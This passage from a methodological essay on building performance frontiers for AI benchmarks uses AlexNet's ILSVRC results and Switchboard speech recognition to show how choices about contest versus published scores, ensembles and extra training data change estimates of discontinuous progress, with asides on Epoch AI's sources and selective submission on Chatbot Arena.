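Most automatic systems keep only the best score in each paper, as Timmer and colleagues point out, and the EFF notebook prioritized results near the frontier. That is enough for one frontier under one set of rules, but it can leave out results needed under other rules. Suppose a paper reports 15% error for an ensemble and 18% for a single network. If the database has only the 15%, a rule against ensembles removes the paper completely, although its 18% may have been the best single-network score at the time.

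It is therefore better to collect every result and apply the rules afterwards. Each result gets one row, with these columns:

| Column | What to enter | Entry for AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, and whether it is a machine or a person | SuperVision (AlexNet), machine |
| Score | The number as printed, and the number after conversion | 0.16422; 16.4% top-5 error |
| Test set | Benchmark and year or version | ILSVRC-2012 |
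| Split | Validation or test | Test |
| Model count | How many trained models produced the predictions | 5 |
| Training data | The benchmark's own data, or what the team added | Supplied data only |
| Source type | Contest page, preprint, conference paper, journal or database | Contest page; also in a conference paper |
| Paper version | The version that contains this score | Published conference version |
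| Dates | Every known date, with what happened on it | October 2012, contest results; December 2012, conference |
| Evidence | The passage or table cell that supports the entry | The contest page's line for this entry |

The source type can follow an existing scheme, such as Epoch AI's. A score that appears unchanged in several places needs only one row, with all its dates. If a revised paper reports a different score, the new score gets its own row.

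It is also worth recording who ran the system, because researchers often rerun older methods for comparison without tuning them as carefully as the original authors did. Ritzert found that 67.1% of papers gave at least one method a significantly worse result than another paper had already reported for it. The score should therefore come from the original paper whenever possible, and a rerun should have a separate row.

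Results that break a rule stay in the table. The human score on CIFAR-10, for example, does no harm if the system column labels it as human, and someone may later want to plot it as a reference line. Keeping such rows also lets others see what the rules excluded and try different rules.

To build a frontier from the table, a program selects the rows that satisfy the chosen rules, sorts them by the chosen kind of date and keeps each result that beats all earlier ones. Changing a rule then means changing a filter, without collecting the data again.

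Old papers often leave out some of this information. The right entry is then "not stated", because a blank cell under model count could easily be mistaken for a single model. The analyst can then build the frontier with and without the uncertain rows. If the 2012 break looks the same both times, the missing details don't matter. Otherwise, the analyst should investigate the rows that differ between the two frontiers.

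## Contest results or the best published results

A frontier can be built from contest results or from published results. A contest series uses the winning score from each edition of a competition. A published series uses the best score that any paper reports on a given test set, whether or not its authors entered a contest.

In the 2012 ILSVRC contest, every team had the same data and deadline, and nobody could check a system against the test labels beforehand. According to the timetable posted by ImageNet (2012), the organisers released the training and validation data in June and the test images, without labels, in July. Teams had until 30 September to submit their predictions. The organisers scored them and published the full results on 13 October. Outside a contest, researchers can report a score whenever they like, and they usually do the scoring themselves.

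### Two series for the same years

Russakovsky and colleagues list the following winners and runners-up. The scores are for systems that used only the supplied training data, and each team appears with its best entry.

| Contest | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | University of Amsterdam | 31.0% |
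| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | National University of Singapore | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | University of Oxford | 7.3% |

The contest series is the column of winners' scores. Its weakness is that the categories changed in 2011 and again in 2012, so its first three points come from three different tests.

A published series can avoid this. The labels of the 2010 test set are public, so researchers could keep scoring new systems on it after the contest. The resulting series has three records, starting with the contest winner's 28.2% error. In 2011, Sánchez and Perronnin's *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* reported 74.3% top-5 accuracy, or 25.7% error. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton then reported 17.0% for AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional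 Neural Networks*, along with their contest results.

The next table applies the excess-years formula to both series, counting each step as one year.

| Series | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Excess years, raw | Excess years, logarithm | Excess years, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Published, 2010 test set | 28.2% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

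The break is a little smaller in the published series, partly because the 17.0% comes from a single network and the 16.4% from an average of five. But it is still clear, even though the categories in this test set never changed. So the new categories of 2011 and 2012 can't be the main reason for the break in the contest series.

The two results from 2011 came from much the same method. Sánchez and Perronnin were the Xerox team that won the 2011 contest, and Russakovsky and colleagues cite their paper as the reference for the winning entry. The error was 25.7% on the 2010 categories and 25.8% on the 2011 categories, which suggests that replacing 321 categories made little difference to the overall difficulty. But the team may have improved the system between the paper and the contest, and a harder test could have cancelled out the improvement.

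Merging the two series into a single "ImageNet" curve would remove the 2011 contest winner. Its 25.8% would not count as a record because the 25.7% result had appeared at a conference in June, months before the contest results.

### The 2012 runner-up

The University of Tokyo's 26.2% error rate in 2012 was slightly worse than Xerox's winning 25.8% the year before. These two results aren't enough to show that the older methods had stopped improving, or that there would have been no progress in 2012 without AlexNet.

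The Tokyo and Xerox scores differ by only 0.4 points. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each system's score could vary with the choice of test images by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set and scoring the system on each. Their 99.9% interval for the Tokyo entry runs from 25.7% to 26.7%, which includes Xerox's score.

The 2012 test was also probably harder, because of the added dog breeds. As a rough measure, a single AlexNet network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 test set and 18.2% on the 2012 validation set, a difference of 1.2 points. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data, so some of that difference may come from a design that suited the 2010 data better.

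On ImageNet's results page, the Xerox team reported that new training methods for its 2012 entry had improved its results on the validation set by about 2% over the previous year's approach. But its contest error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. If the 2% means percentage points, the old approach would have had an error of about 29% in 2012, roughly 3 points worse than in 2011.

The score of the runner-up, Tokyo, is compatible with anything from stagnation to the previous year's rate of progress, depending on how much harder the test had become. If the test was 1.2 points harder, the score is equivalent to an error rate of about 25% on the earlier categories, which would be slow progress. If it was 3 points harder, the score is equivalent to about 23%, and the older methods were improving as fast as they had the year before.

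Scores below the top one did improve. The Tokyo team cut its error from 36.0% to 26.2% in a year, and the runner-up's error fell by 2.6 points in 2011 and 4.8 points in 2012. Much of this looks like other teams catching up with Xerox, the 2011 winner, which had used Fisher vectors, one way of combining hand-designed image features. In 2012 the entries from Tokyo, Oxford and Amsterdam all built on the same approach, and their errors were between 26.2% and 29.6%.

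The runner-up's result does show the size of AlexNet's lead on a single test. Both systems labelled the same 100,000 images, so changes in the categories don't affect the 9.8-point gap between them. According to ImageNet's analysis of the contest, AlexNet beat the Tokyo system on nearly all the categories, so its lead didn't depend on a few favourable ones. But this compares two methods at one time, so it can't replace an estimate of how fast the record had been falling.

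### Who takes part and who sees the labels

The main argument for a contest series is that its scores are comparable. The organisers score every entry with the same program and set the rules on training data. A published series depends on researchers all following the same procedure and describing it in their papers.

The main argument against using contest results is that they depend on which teams enter. Eleven teams took part in ILSVRC in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. NEC, which won in 2010, did not appear in the next two contests. The 2011 "record" is therefore the best of only four entrants. Nobody knows what NEC would have scored, but if it had returned in 2011 with an improved system and scored 24%, the earlier rate of progress would have been 4.2 points a year instead of 2.4, and AlexNet's excess on the raw scale would have dropped from 2.9 years to 0.8.

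A series of published results can include groups that never enter contests. It also dates improvements more precisely, because papers appear throughout the year. A contest series can change only once a year, so a method perfected in January looks as if it arrived in the autumn, and two improvements in the same year look like one large one.

Published results carry a higher risk of tuning on the test set than contest results do. A researcher who has the test labels can use them to choose between versions of a system, which makes the test score too optimistic, just as it does with validation scores. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had the 2010 labels and worked mainly with that dataset, although they describe using validation data to choose settings. Their contest entry did about equally well on labels they had never seen, which is a reassuring check that most published scores lack.

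Hidden labels reduce the risk but don't remove it. After the 2012 contest, the organisers opened a server that scored new submissions on the hidden labels, so a series of published results could be scored in the same way as contest entries. ImageNet (2015) restated the server's limit of two submissions a week when it announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around it. In a follow-up notice, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu. Between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, the team made at least 200 submissions through at least 30 accounts, when the limit would have allowed about 48.

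The organisers explained that making many submissions helps a team in two ways. It can submit many nearly identical systems and keep the one that happens to score best, or it can use the test scores to decide which ideas to pursue. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. Each submission reveals a little about the hidden labels, so hiding them gives less protection the more submissions a team can make.

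For the 2012 break, results on the 2010 test set make the better main series, because a fixed test matters more here than strict contest conditions. An analyst can use the contest series to check for tuning to the test set. The two series should be drawn as separate curves, and above all, the analyst should not switch from one to the other at 2012.

### A benchmark without a contest

Often there was no contest, so the frontier has to use the best published results. For example, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also tested a version of AlexNet on a much larger ImageNet collection, with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result.

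This collection has no official test set. Researchers conventionally use half of the images for training and half for testing, and each group makes its own split. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton state that using different splits does not affect the results appreciably. That is plausible if the splits are random, because with more than 4 million test images, chance differences between splits should change the error by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Tuning is a bigger worry because every group has all the labels.

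Excess years can't show whether the 20-point fall was a larger break than the one in ILSVRC, because that measure needs an earlier trend and two top-5 scores don't provide one. Top-1 scores go back further. Sánchez and Perronnin reported a top-1 accuracy of 16.7% on about 10,000 categories, a relative improvement of 160% over the previous best, which implies the previous best was about 6.4%.

| Year | Result | Top-1 error | Improvement (points) |
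|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Previous best, as implied by the 160% | about 93.6% | |
| 2011 | Sánchez and Perronnin | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| 2012 | Best published before AlexNet | 78.1% | 5.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet variant | 67.4% | 10.7 |

In this series, AlexNet's improvement is hardly bigger than the one in 2011. Older methods gained 7.75 points a year from 2010 to 2012, so AlexNet's gain equals about 1.4 years of progress at that rate, and it came within months of the previous record. This break from the trend is much smaller than in either ILSVRC series.

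The starting point of this series is doubtful, though. Few people had tried to classify 10,000 categories by 2010, so the first big gains were probably easy. Still, the same network in the same year looks like an enormous improvement on one metric and a fairly ordinary one on another, and there are no contest results to help decide between them.

### How current databases treat their sources

Evaluations of language models involve the same trade-off. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on the models' developers for the other 14.

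Epoch AI's own runs come closest to a contest, because one organisation tests all the models in a consistent way. Scores reported by developers are more like a series of published results. The two can differ considerably for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% accuracy for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but can't say which ones, since developers often don't publish their prompts. A frontier that switched between these two sources could show a jump of 10 points, about the size of AlexNet's, without any change in the model.

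The independent figure isn't always the right one, because uniform rules can understate what a model is able to do. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get 25%. Independent testing also leaves some models out. Epoch AI can't run a model that its developer keeps for internal use, just as a contest can't score a team that doesn't enter.

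### Selective submission to leaderboards

An outside leaderboard is like a contest with no closing date, but it may not offer the same protection if developers can withhold scores they don't like.

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Academic labs tested no private versions.

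Suppose a company tests N versions, and version k gets the measured score sₖ. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and so on average

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[sₖ]

The left side is the expected score of the version that scored highest, and the right side is the expected score of any one version. Choosing the maximum means that the published score partly reflects good luck.

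Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. The second point is true but doesn't resolve the objection, because a company that keeps the higher of two statistically indistinguishable scores still gains from luck.

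Arena is more convincing on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on Arena's leaderboard.

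If the versions really differ, testing also helps a company find the one that voters prefer, which Arena regards as a useful service. The winner's score is then partly due to luck and partly a real achievement, though perhaps one specific to this leaderboard.

Even a small bias matters for a frontier, because only the top scores count. On 20 November 2024 an OpenAI model replaced a Google model at the top of Chatbot Arena, and a day later a newer Google model replaced it. Singh and colleagues think such rapid changes are hard to explain unless companies were testing several versions at once.

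ILSVRC also allowed multiple entries, but it published them. ImageNet's page for 2012 lists 16 entries in the classification task. The Tokyo team's four entries range from 26.2% to 27.0%, showing that picking its best entry gained the team at most 0.8 points. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently too, and to limit the number of private versions. Arena did not promise that. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. An analyst can wait for those votes before entering the score as a record.

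## Ensembles and averaged predictions

AlexNet averaged the predictions of five networks to reach an error rate of 16.4% in ILSVRC-2012, the lowest for any entry that used only the supplied training data. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%. The 2011 winner's error rate was 25.8%, so the improvement is 9.4 points if ensembles are eligible for the frontier and 7.6 points if they aren't. But the best systems of 2010 and 2011 were ensembles too, so excluding ensembles would also change the scores for those years.

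### Why averaging lowers error

Suppose three classifiers choose between two labels for each of four images. The table shows the probability that each classifier assigns to the correct label. A classifier gets an image right if this probability is above 0.5.

| Image | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
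| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

Each classifier gets two images wrong, but the average gets only one wrong. On each of the first three images, a different classifier makes a mistake and the other two outweigh it. On the fourth, all three make the same mistake, so averaging doesn't help.

The benefit therefore depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If each model's output has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of N models has an error variance of

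ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

AlexNet's five networks seem to have failed mostly on the same images. If each had missed the correct label on 18.2% of images independently of the others, at least three of the five would have missed it on fewer than 5% of images, but averaging their predictions still gave an error of 16.4%.

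### AlexNet with one network

The 18.2% in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* is a validation score, but the five-network average scored 16.4% on both the validation and test sets, so the comparison is reasonable.

Using AlexNet's single-network error of 18.2% in the contest series reduces its excess from 2.9 to 2.2 years on the raw scale, from 4.1 to 2.9 on the logarithmic scale and from 5.7 to 3.9 on the reciprocal scale. Averaging accounts for about a fifth of the 9.4-point improvement. But the smaller excesses compare a single network with older systems that could still combine several classifiers.

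### The older systems without averaging

The team that won the 2010 contest computed six sets of image features. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011) explain in *Large-scale Image Classification* that they trained a separate classifier on each set and combined the scores. The combination had an error of 28.2%. *ImageNet classification*, the team's contest slides (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), gives the accuracy of their best single method as "~65%", an error of about 35%.

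The best system of 2011 averaged two classifiers, one using SIFT features and the other using colour. Sánchez and Perronnin report 67.9% accuracy for the SIFT classifier alone and 74.3% for the average, so the error fell from 32.1% to 25.7%.

These scores all come from the 2010 test set, where a single AlexNet network had an error of 17.0%. No five-network score has been published for that set. If averaging had helped as much there as it did on the 2012 data, the error would have been about 15.2%.

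The next table uses these numbers to compare four rules.

| Rule | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Jump (points) | Excess years, raw | Excess years, logarithm | Excess years, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles allowed throughout | 28.2% | 25.7% | about 15.2% | 10.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Single models throughout | about 35% | 32.1% | 17.0% | 15.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Ensembles removed only after the break | 28.2% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
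| Ensembles removed only before the break | about 35% | 32.1% | about 15.2% | 16.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Applying the rule to only one side gives a jump of 8.7 or 16.9 points, compared with 10.5 or 15.1 when both sides follow the same rule. It's easy to treat the two sides differently by accident. Someone who collects the best published scores on the 2010 test set gets the result in the third row, because the older papers reported combinations and the AlexNet paper reported one network.

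A rule against ensembles makes AlexNet look more impressive if it is applied consistently, because the older systems gained 6 or 7 points from combining classifiers and AlexNet gained only about 2.

The single-model figures are sensitive to rounding, though. The "~65%" could be anything from 64.5% to 65.5%, and that range alone puts the excess on the reciprocal scale anywhere from 8.3 to 11.8 years, on either side of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

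### More models or more information?

The older ensembles gained more partly because their members used different information. SIFT features don't encode colour, so adding a colour classifier gives the system new information as well as another prediction. By contrast, AlexNet's five networks all took the same pixels as input.

A fairer single-model version of the 2011 system would join the SIFT and colour features into one long vector and train one classifier on it. Two entries on ImageNet's 2012 results page suggest that this might have worked almost as well as averaging separate classifiers. The Oxford team's baseline joined the two kinds of features and had an error of 27.3%. Xerox trained separate classifiers on similar features, averaged their scores and got 27.1%. If joining had worked equally well in 2011, a single classifier would have had an error of about 26%, not 32.1%.

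The two teams' systems also differed in other ways, which confounds the comparison. The Amsterdam team wrote that combining separate classifiers was more precise than joining the features, but it gave no figures. Xerox entered a version with joined features that had an error of 33.4%, but this version used about 64,000 numbers per image instead of about a million, which could entirely explain its worse score.

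The 2010 runner-up raises a similar problem. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010) reports an error of 33.6% with SIFT and colour features. It gives a separate training time for each type of feature, which suggests two classifiers, but doesn't explain how they were combined. If the result came from one classifier on joined features, 33.6% replaces 35% as the single-model record for 2010. The rate of improvement before AlexNet then falls from 2.9 to 1.5 points a year, and AlexNet's excess on the raw scale rises from 4.2 to 9.1 years.

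AlexNet's lead in 2012 depends much less on these choices. Among single models, AlexNet's 18.2% was 9.1 points ahead of Oxford's 27.3%. Among ensembles, it led the University of Tokyo's entry, a weighted sum of four classifiers, by 9.8 points. Averaging therefore explains very little of the gap between the old and new methods, and most of the uncertainty about the break comes from the earlier trend.

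Oxford's description of its baseline uses "ensemble" to mean a set of 1,000 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category. Each classifier handles a different category, so the baseline still counts as a single model. Excluding every entry whose description contains the word would therefore wrongly remove the best single-model entry among the older methods.

### One network, ten crops

A single network can also average its own predictions. AlexNet processed 224 × 224 pixel crops of 256 × 256 pixel images. To classify an image, the program cropped the four corners and the centre, added a mirror image of each, ran the network on all ten crops and averaged the results. On the 2010 test set, this gave a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 18.3% without averaging.

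The 1.3-point gain is not much smaller than the 1.8 points from using five networks. A rule that excluded the 1.3-point gain would reduce AlexNet's improvement on the 2011 record of 25.7% from 8.7 to 7.4 points, and its excess on the raw scale from 2.5 to 2.0 years.

It makes more sense to count a network that averages its predictions over ten crops as a single model, because all ten predictions come from the same trained weights. Older systems also examined many parts of each image. Sánchez and Perronnin's system took about 10,000 small patches at several scales and summarised them in one vector. Banning multiple crops would restrict neural networks but not these older systems.

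The network still has to run ten times for each image, so the results table should have a column for the number of crops. If later systems use many more crops than AlexNet did, an analyst can check how much of their improvement comes from the extra crops.

Dropout, a training technique that AlexNet used, is another borderline case. It switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network processes a training image. In effect, this trains a huge number of smaller networks that share weights, and the full network approximates their average. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* presents dropout as an efficient form of model combination that only about doubles the training time. But the result is one network with one set of weights, and excluding networks trained this way would leave no single-model score for AlexNet.

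### Combined systems in speech recognition

Speech researchers were also combining systems long before deep networks became dominant. In the Switchboard comparison by Hinton and colleagues, the deep network beat a combination of older mixture systems by only 0.1 points. A single-model rule would exclude that combination. Unless the analyst found a better single mixture system, the deep network would then be compared with the 27.4% baseline, and its improvement would rise from 0.1 points to 8.9. Some of the gap between the baseline and the combination comes from the combination's larger training set.

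In *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (September 2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues built 15 acoustic models, which match sound to speech units in a speech recogniser. They started with the best model and repeatedly added others that improved the combination, using separate development recordings to choose the models and their weights. Of the seven models they kept, the best had a word error rate of 6.9% by itself and the worst 8.2%, but together they reached 6.3%. Even the worst model improved the combination, which makes sense if it made different mistakes from the others.

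The previous best result was 6.6%, from a combined IBM system. If ensembles are allowed, Microsoft's 6.3% is a record by 0.3 points. If ensembles are excluded for both companies, Microsoft's 6.9% is a record, since Xiong and colleagues believed it was the best result without system combination. Excluding Microsoft's combination but keeping IBM's would leave Microsoft without a record, because 6.9% is worse than 6.6%.

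Even the 6.9% system averaged some predictions. It used one acoustic model but several language models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is. Two neural language models processed the words forwards and two processed them backwards, and the system averaged each pair with a simpler model based on word counts. In a test with an earlier acoustic model, adding the second network in each direction lowered the error only from 8.6% to 8.5%.

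Researchers don't always use the term "single system" in the same way. In the follow-up paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), the Microsoft team trained two acoustic networks independently, combined their outputs with a tuned weight, and called the result their "best single system".

A team can even turn an ensemble into one network. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) trained two networks with word error rates of 9.9% and 10.4%. Averaging their scores gave 9.4%. They then joined the networks' final layers so that the merged network initially computed the same average, and trained it further, but the error was still 9.4%. Merging less fully trained versions of the two networks and then finishing the training gave 9.3%. The merged network is technically one model, but averaging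 alone gave nearly all of its advantage over the separate networks.

### Should ensembles count?

The main reason to include ensembles is that a frontier should show the best performance anyone had achieved by each date. AlexNet's five networks together labeled the test images with an error rate of 16.4% in 2012, so excluding them would understate what was possible that year.

A single-model frontier is also hard to construct in practice for the years before 2012, because the leading teams designed their systems as combinations and mentioned single-model scores only in passing, if at all. It has to rely on approximate figures, such as Lin and colleagues' "~65%", or on parts of a system that nobody had tried to optimize as standalone models.

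The argument against including ensembles in the frontier is that they gain accuracy by using more computation. AlexNet took five to six days to train, so five similar networks would take 25 to 30 days on the same machine. A team with more hardware could set a record by training more networks with a known method. Such a record is misleading if the frontier is meant to measure improvements in methods. The system may also be too slow or expensive for most users.

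But a single model can also become more accurate by using more computation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared their network with a smaller one that ran on one graphics card and had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The larger network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower. It would be odd to accept that improvement and reject the 1.8 points from averaging because they came from extra computation.

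Limiting the comparison to single models doesn't make old and new systems equal in computation. Sánchez and Perronnin needed about 3.5 days on a 16-processor machine for each of their two classifiers, including feature extraction. Lin and colleagues used 12 eight-core machines for up to a week to train their six. The number of models is a poor substitute for computing time, so someone who mainly cares about computation would do better to record the time directly.

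### A workable rule

For the 2012 break, the main frontier should include ensembles both before and after the break, and a separate curve should show the single-model frontier. A result is an ensemble if it combines the predictions of two or more separately trained models that do the same job.

| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| One network averaged over ten crops | Single model |
| One network trained with dropout | Single model |
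| One classifier trained on joined features | Single model |
| A yes-or-no classifier for each category | Single model |
| Classifiers trained on different features, with combined scores | Ensemble |
| Five similar networks, with averaged predictions | Ensemble |
| Two trained networks merged and trained further | Ensemble |

The merged network is the most debatable entry. Counting it as an ensemble stops teams from avoiding the rule by joining finished networks at the last layer. For speech, it is more practical to apply the rule only to acoustic models and note any averaging of language models separately. Microsoft's 6.9% then counts as a single-model result, but its later result from two combined networks does not.

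Contest pages don't always give the number of models used in each entry. On ImageNet's 2012 results page, the description of AlexNet's 16.4% entry includes only the fact that it used the supplied training data, so an analyst needs the paper to learn that there were five networks. Some entries on ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) have labels such as "single model", but these need checking too. One team's single model and its combination of three models both have an error of 26.204%. Two different systems would rarely have the same error rate on 100,000 images, so the team may have submitted the same predictions twice or mislabelled an entry.

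If an ensemble's paper gives no single-model score, the single-model curve should omit the system rather than use its combined score. The estimated 15.2% for five AlexNet networks is useful for testing how much the rule matters, but it doesn't belong on the frontier because nobody reported achieving it on the 2010 test set. The published record on that test set remains 17.0%, with a note that it came from one network and the two records before it came from combinations.

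## Extra training data and other restrictions on a record

People often give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Both are ILSVRC-2012 results, from different entries by the same team. For the 15.3% entry, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used ImageNet's full autumn 2011 release, which had about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The contest supplied only 1.28 million images. Which score counts as the record depends on whether the frontier allows results that used extra training data.

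### AlexNet's pre-trained networks

The team trained two networks on the whole release (pre-training) and then continued training them on the contest's images (fine-tuning). It averaged their predictions with those of the five networks that produced the 16.4% result. The 15.3% result therefore reflects both more data and averaging over more networks, and single-network scores help separate their effects.

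| System | Contest images only | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| Ensemble | 16.4% (five networks) | 15.3% (the same five plus two pre-trained) |

Pre-training lowered a single network's error by 1.6 points, and averaging five ordinary networks lowered it by 1.8. The seven-network ensemble was 2.9 points better than one ordinary network, less than the 3.4-point sum of those two gains. One likely reason is that only two of the seven networks were pre-trained on the extra images.

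Most of the 1.1-point difference between the ensembles probably comes from pre-training. If error falls in proportion to the variance of the average, using seven ordinary networks instead of five would have reduced error by only about 0.1 points. But the pre-trained networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the additional images may not account for the whole improvement.

Using 15.3% as the 2012 record raises AlexNet's excess in the contest series from 2.9 to 3.4 years on the raw scale, from 4.1 to 4.9 on the logarithmic scale and from 5.7 to 7.1 on the reciprocal scale. The earlier scores don't change, because Russakovsky and colleagues list no entries with outside data for 2010 or 2011. This makes the comparison uneven, since nobody knows how well the 2011 winner would have done with 15 million images. The abstract of the AlexNet paper has the same problem, because it compares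 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%. That gap is 10.9 points, while the gap on equal data was 9.8.

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the competition, say they compare years using only systems trained on the supplied data. But their 2012 figure for locating objects, 33.5%, comes from an AlexNet entry trained with extra images. The figure using only the supplied data was 34.2%.

Extra training data is not a concern for AlexNet's result on the 2010 test set. The network that scored 17.0% top-5 error was trained only on the supplied images, and the team reported no pre-trained score on that test set.

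### The Switchboard comparison

Restrictions make a much bigger difference in speech recognition. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) describes a Microsoft experiment, first published in 2011, in which a mixture system and a deep network were trained on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. One test used the Switchboard part of Hub5'00, about 21,400 words of conversation from an evaluation in 2000. The mixture system had a word error rate of 23.6% and the deep network 16.1%.

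The same group's best older system had already reached 17.1%. It was trained on 2,000 hours of calls from Fisher, a newer collection, and it adapted to each speaker. An adaptive system makes a rough transcript, uses it to adjust its models to the speaker's voice, and then transcribes the recording again. The two 309-hour systems transcribed each recording once and used the same models for every speaker.

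The deep network improves on the record by 7.5 points if the record is limited to single-pass systems trained on 309 hours of speech, but by only 1.0 point, or about 210 words in the whole test, without those restrictions.

The contrast is even greater on the Fisher calls in RT03S, a test set from 2003. The deep network's 18.5% was 8.9 points better than the 309-hour mixture system's result but only 0.1 points better than the older adapted system's. On the Switchboard part of RT03S, which Hinton and colleagues leave out of their review, the older system's 25.2% beat the network's 27.5%.

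The restricted systems' 309-hour limit on Switchboard data applied only to recordings. According to Hinton and colleagues, both systems used a language model that Microsoft had built from written text and the transcripts of the 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. A results table for speech benchmarks therefore needs separate columns for training audio and training text.

### Stronger older systems

Microsoft's 17.1% was only one group's best result, and other laboratories had worked on these tests for years. Saon and colleagues report that Cambridge University reached 19.3% in the 2000 evaluation. The Cambridge system adapted to speakers but was trained on only about 265 hours of speech. So if the rule limits the amount of training speech but allows speaker adaptation, the deep network's improvement on Hub5'00 is at most 3.2 points.

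A mixture system listed in *Deep Speech* (2014) scored 18.6% on the same test. It came out after Microsoft's network, so it can't serve as the earlier record. But it suggests that the older method could do much better than Microsoft's 23.6% baseline.

Saon and colleagues also mention a 2004 IBM score of 15.2%, which is better than the deep network's 16.1% but doesn't belong on a Hub5'00 curve because it comes from a different test. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) lists it as the score on the 2004 evaluation set.

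The same IBM system, a mixture system from 2004 trained on 2,100 hours of speech, had an error rate of 16.1% on the whole of RT03S. Microsoft's 2011 deep network had an error rate of about 23% overall, with 18.5% on one part and 27.5% on the other. The IBM system therefore made about 30% fewer errors on this test.

BBN, an American research company, built another strong system. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports an error of 17.9% on the Fisher part of the 2003 test after training on 2,300 hours of speech. With 370 hours of speech plus the Fisher transcripts, the error was 19.0%. Both scores come from an early stage of development, before BBN added training methods that lowered the error further on another test.

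The next table shows how the deep network's improvement changes as the rule becomes less strict.

| Test | What the rule allows | Best older score | Deep network, 2011 | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | 309 hours of speech, one pass | 23.6% | 16.1% | 7.5 |
| | About 300 hours, with adaptation | 19.3% | 16.1% | 3.2 |
| | Anything | 17.1% | 16.1% | 1.0 |
| RT03S, Fisher part | 309 hours of speech, one pass | 27.4% | 18.5% | 8.9 |
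| | Up to 370 hours, with adaptation | 19.0% | 18.5% | 0.5 |
| | Anything | 17.9% | 18.5% | No record |

Allowing adaptation shrinks the improvement more than allowing extra speech does. The split is rough because the rows compare different laboratories' systems, which differed in many other ways. But within BBN's own system, adding 1,930 hours of Fisher recordings, with a larger acoustic model to make use of them, lowered the error on the Fisher part by only 1.1 points. Labeling the older systems only as "extra data" therefore leaves out the more important difference, adaptation.

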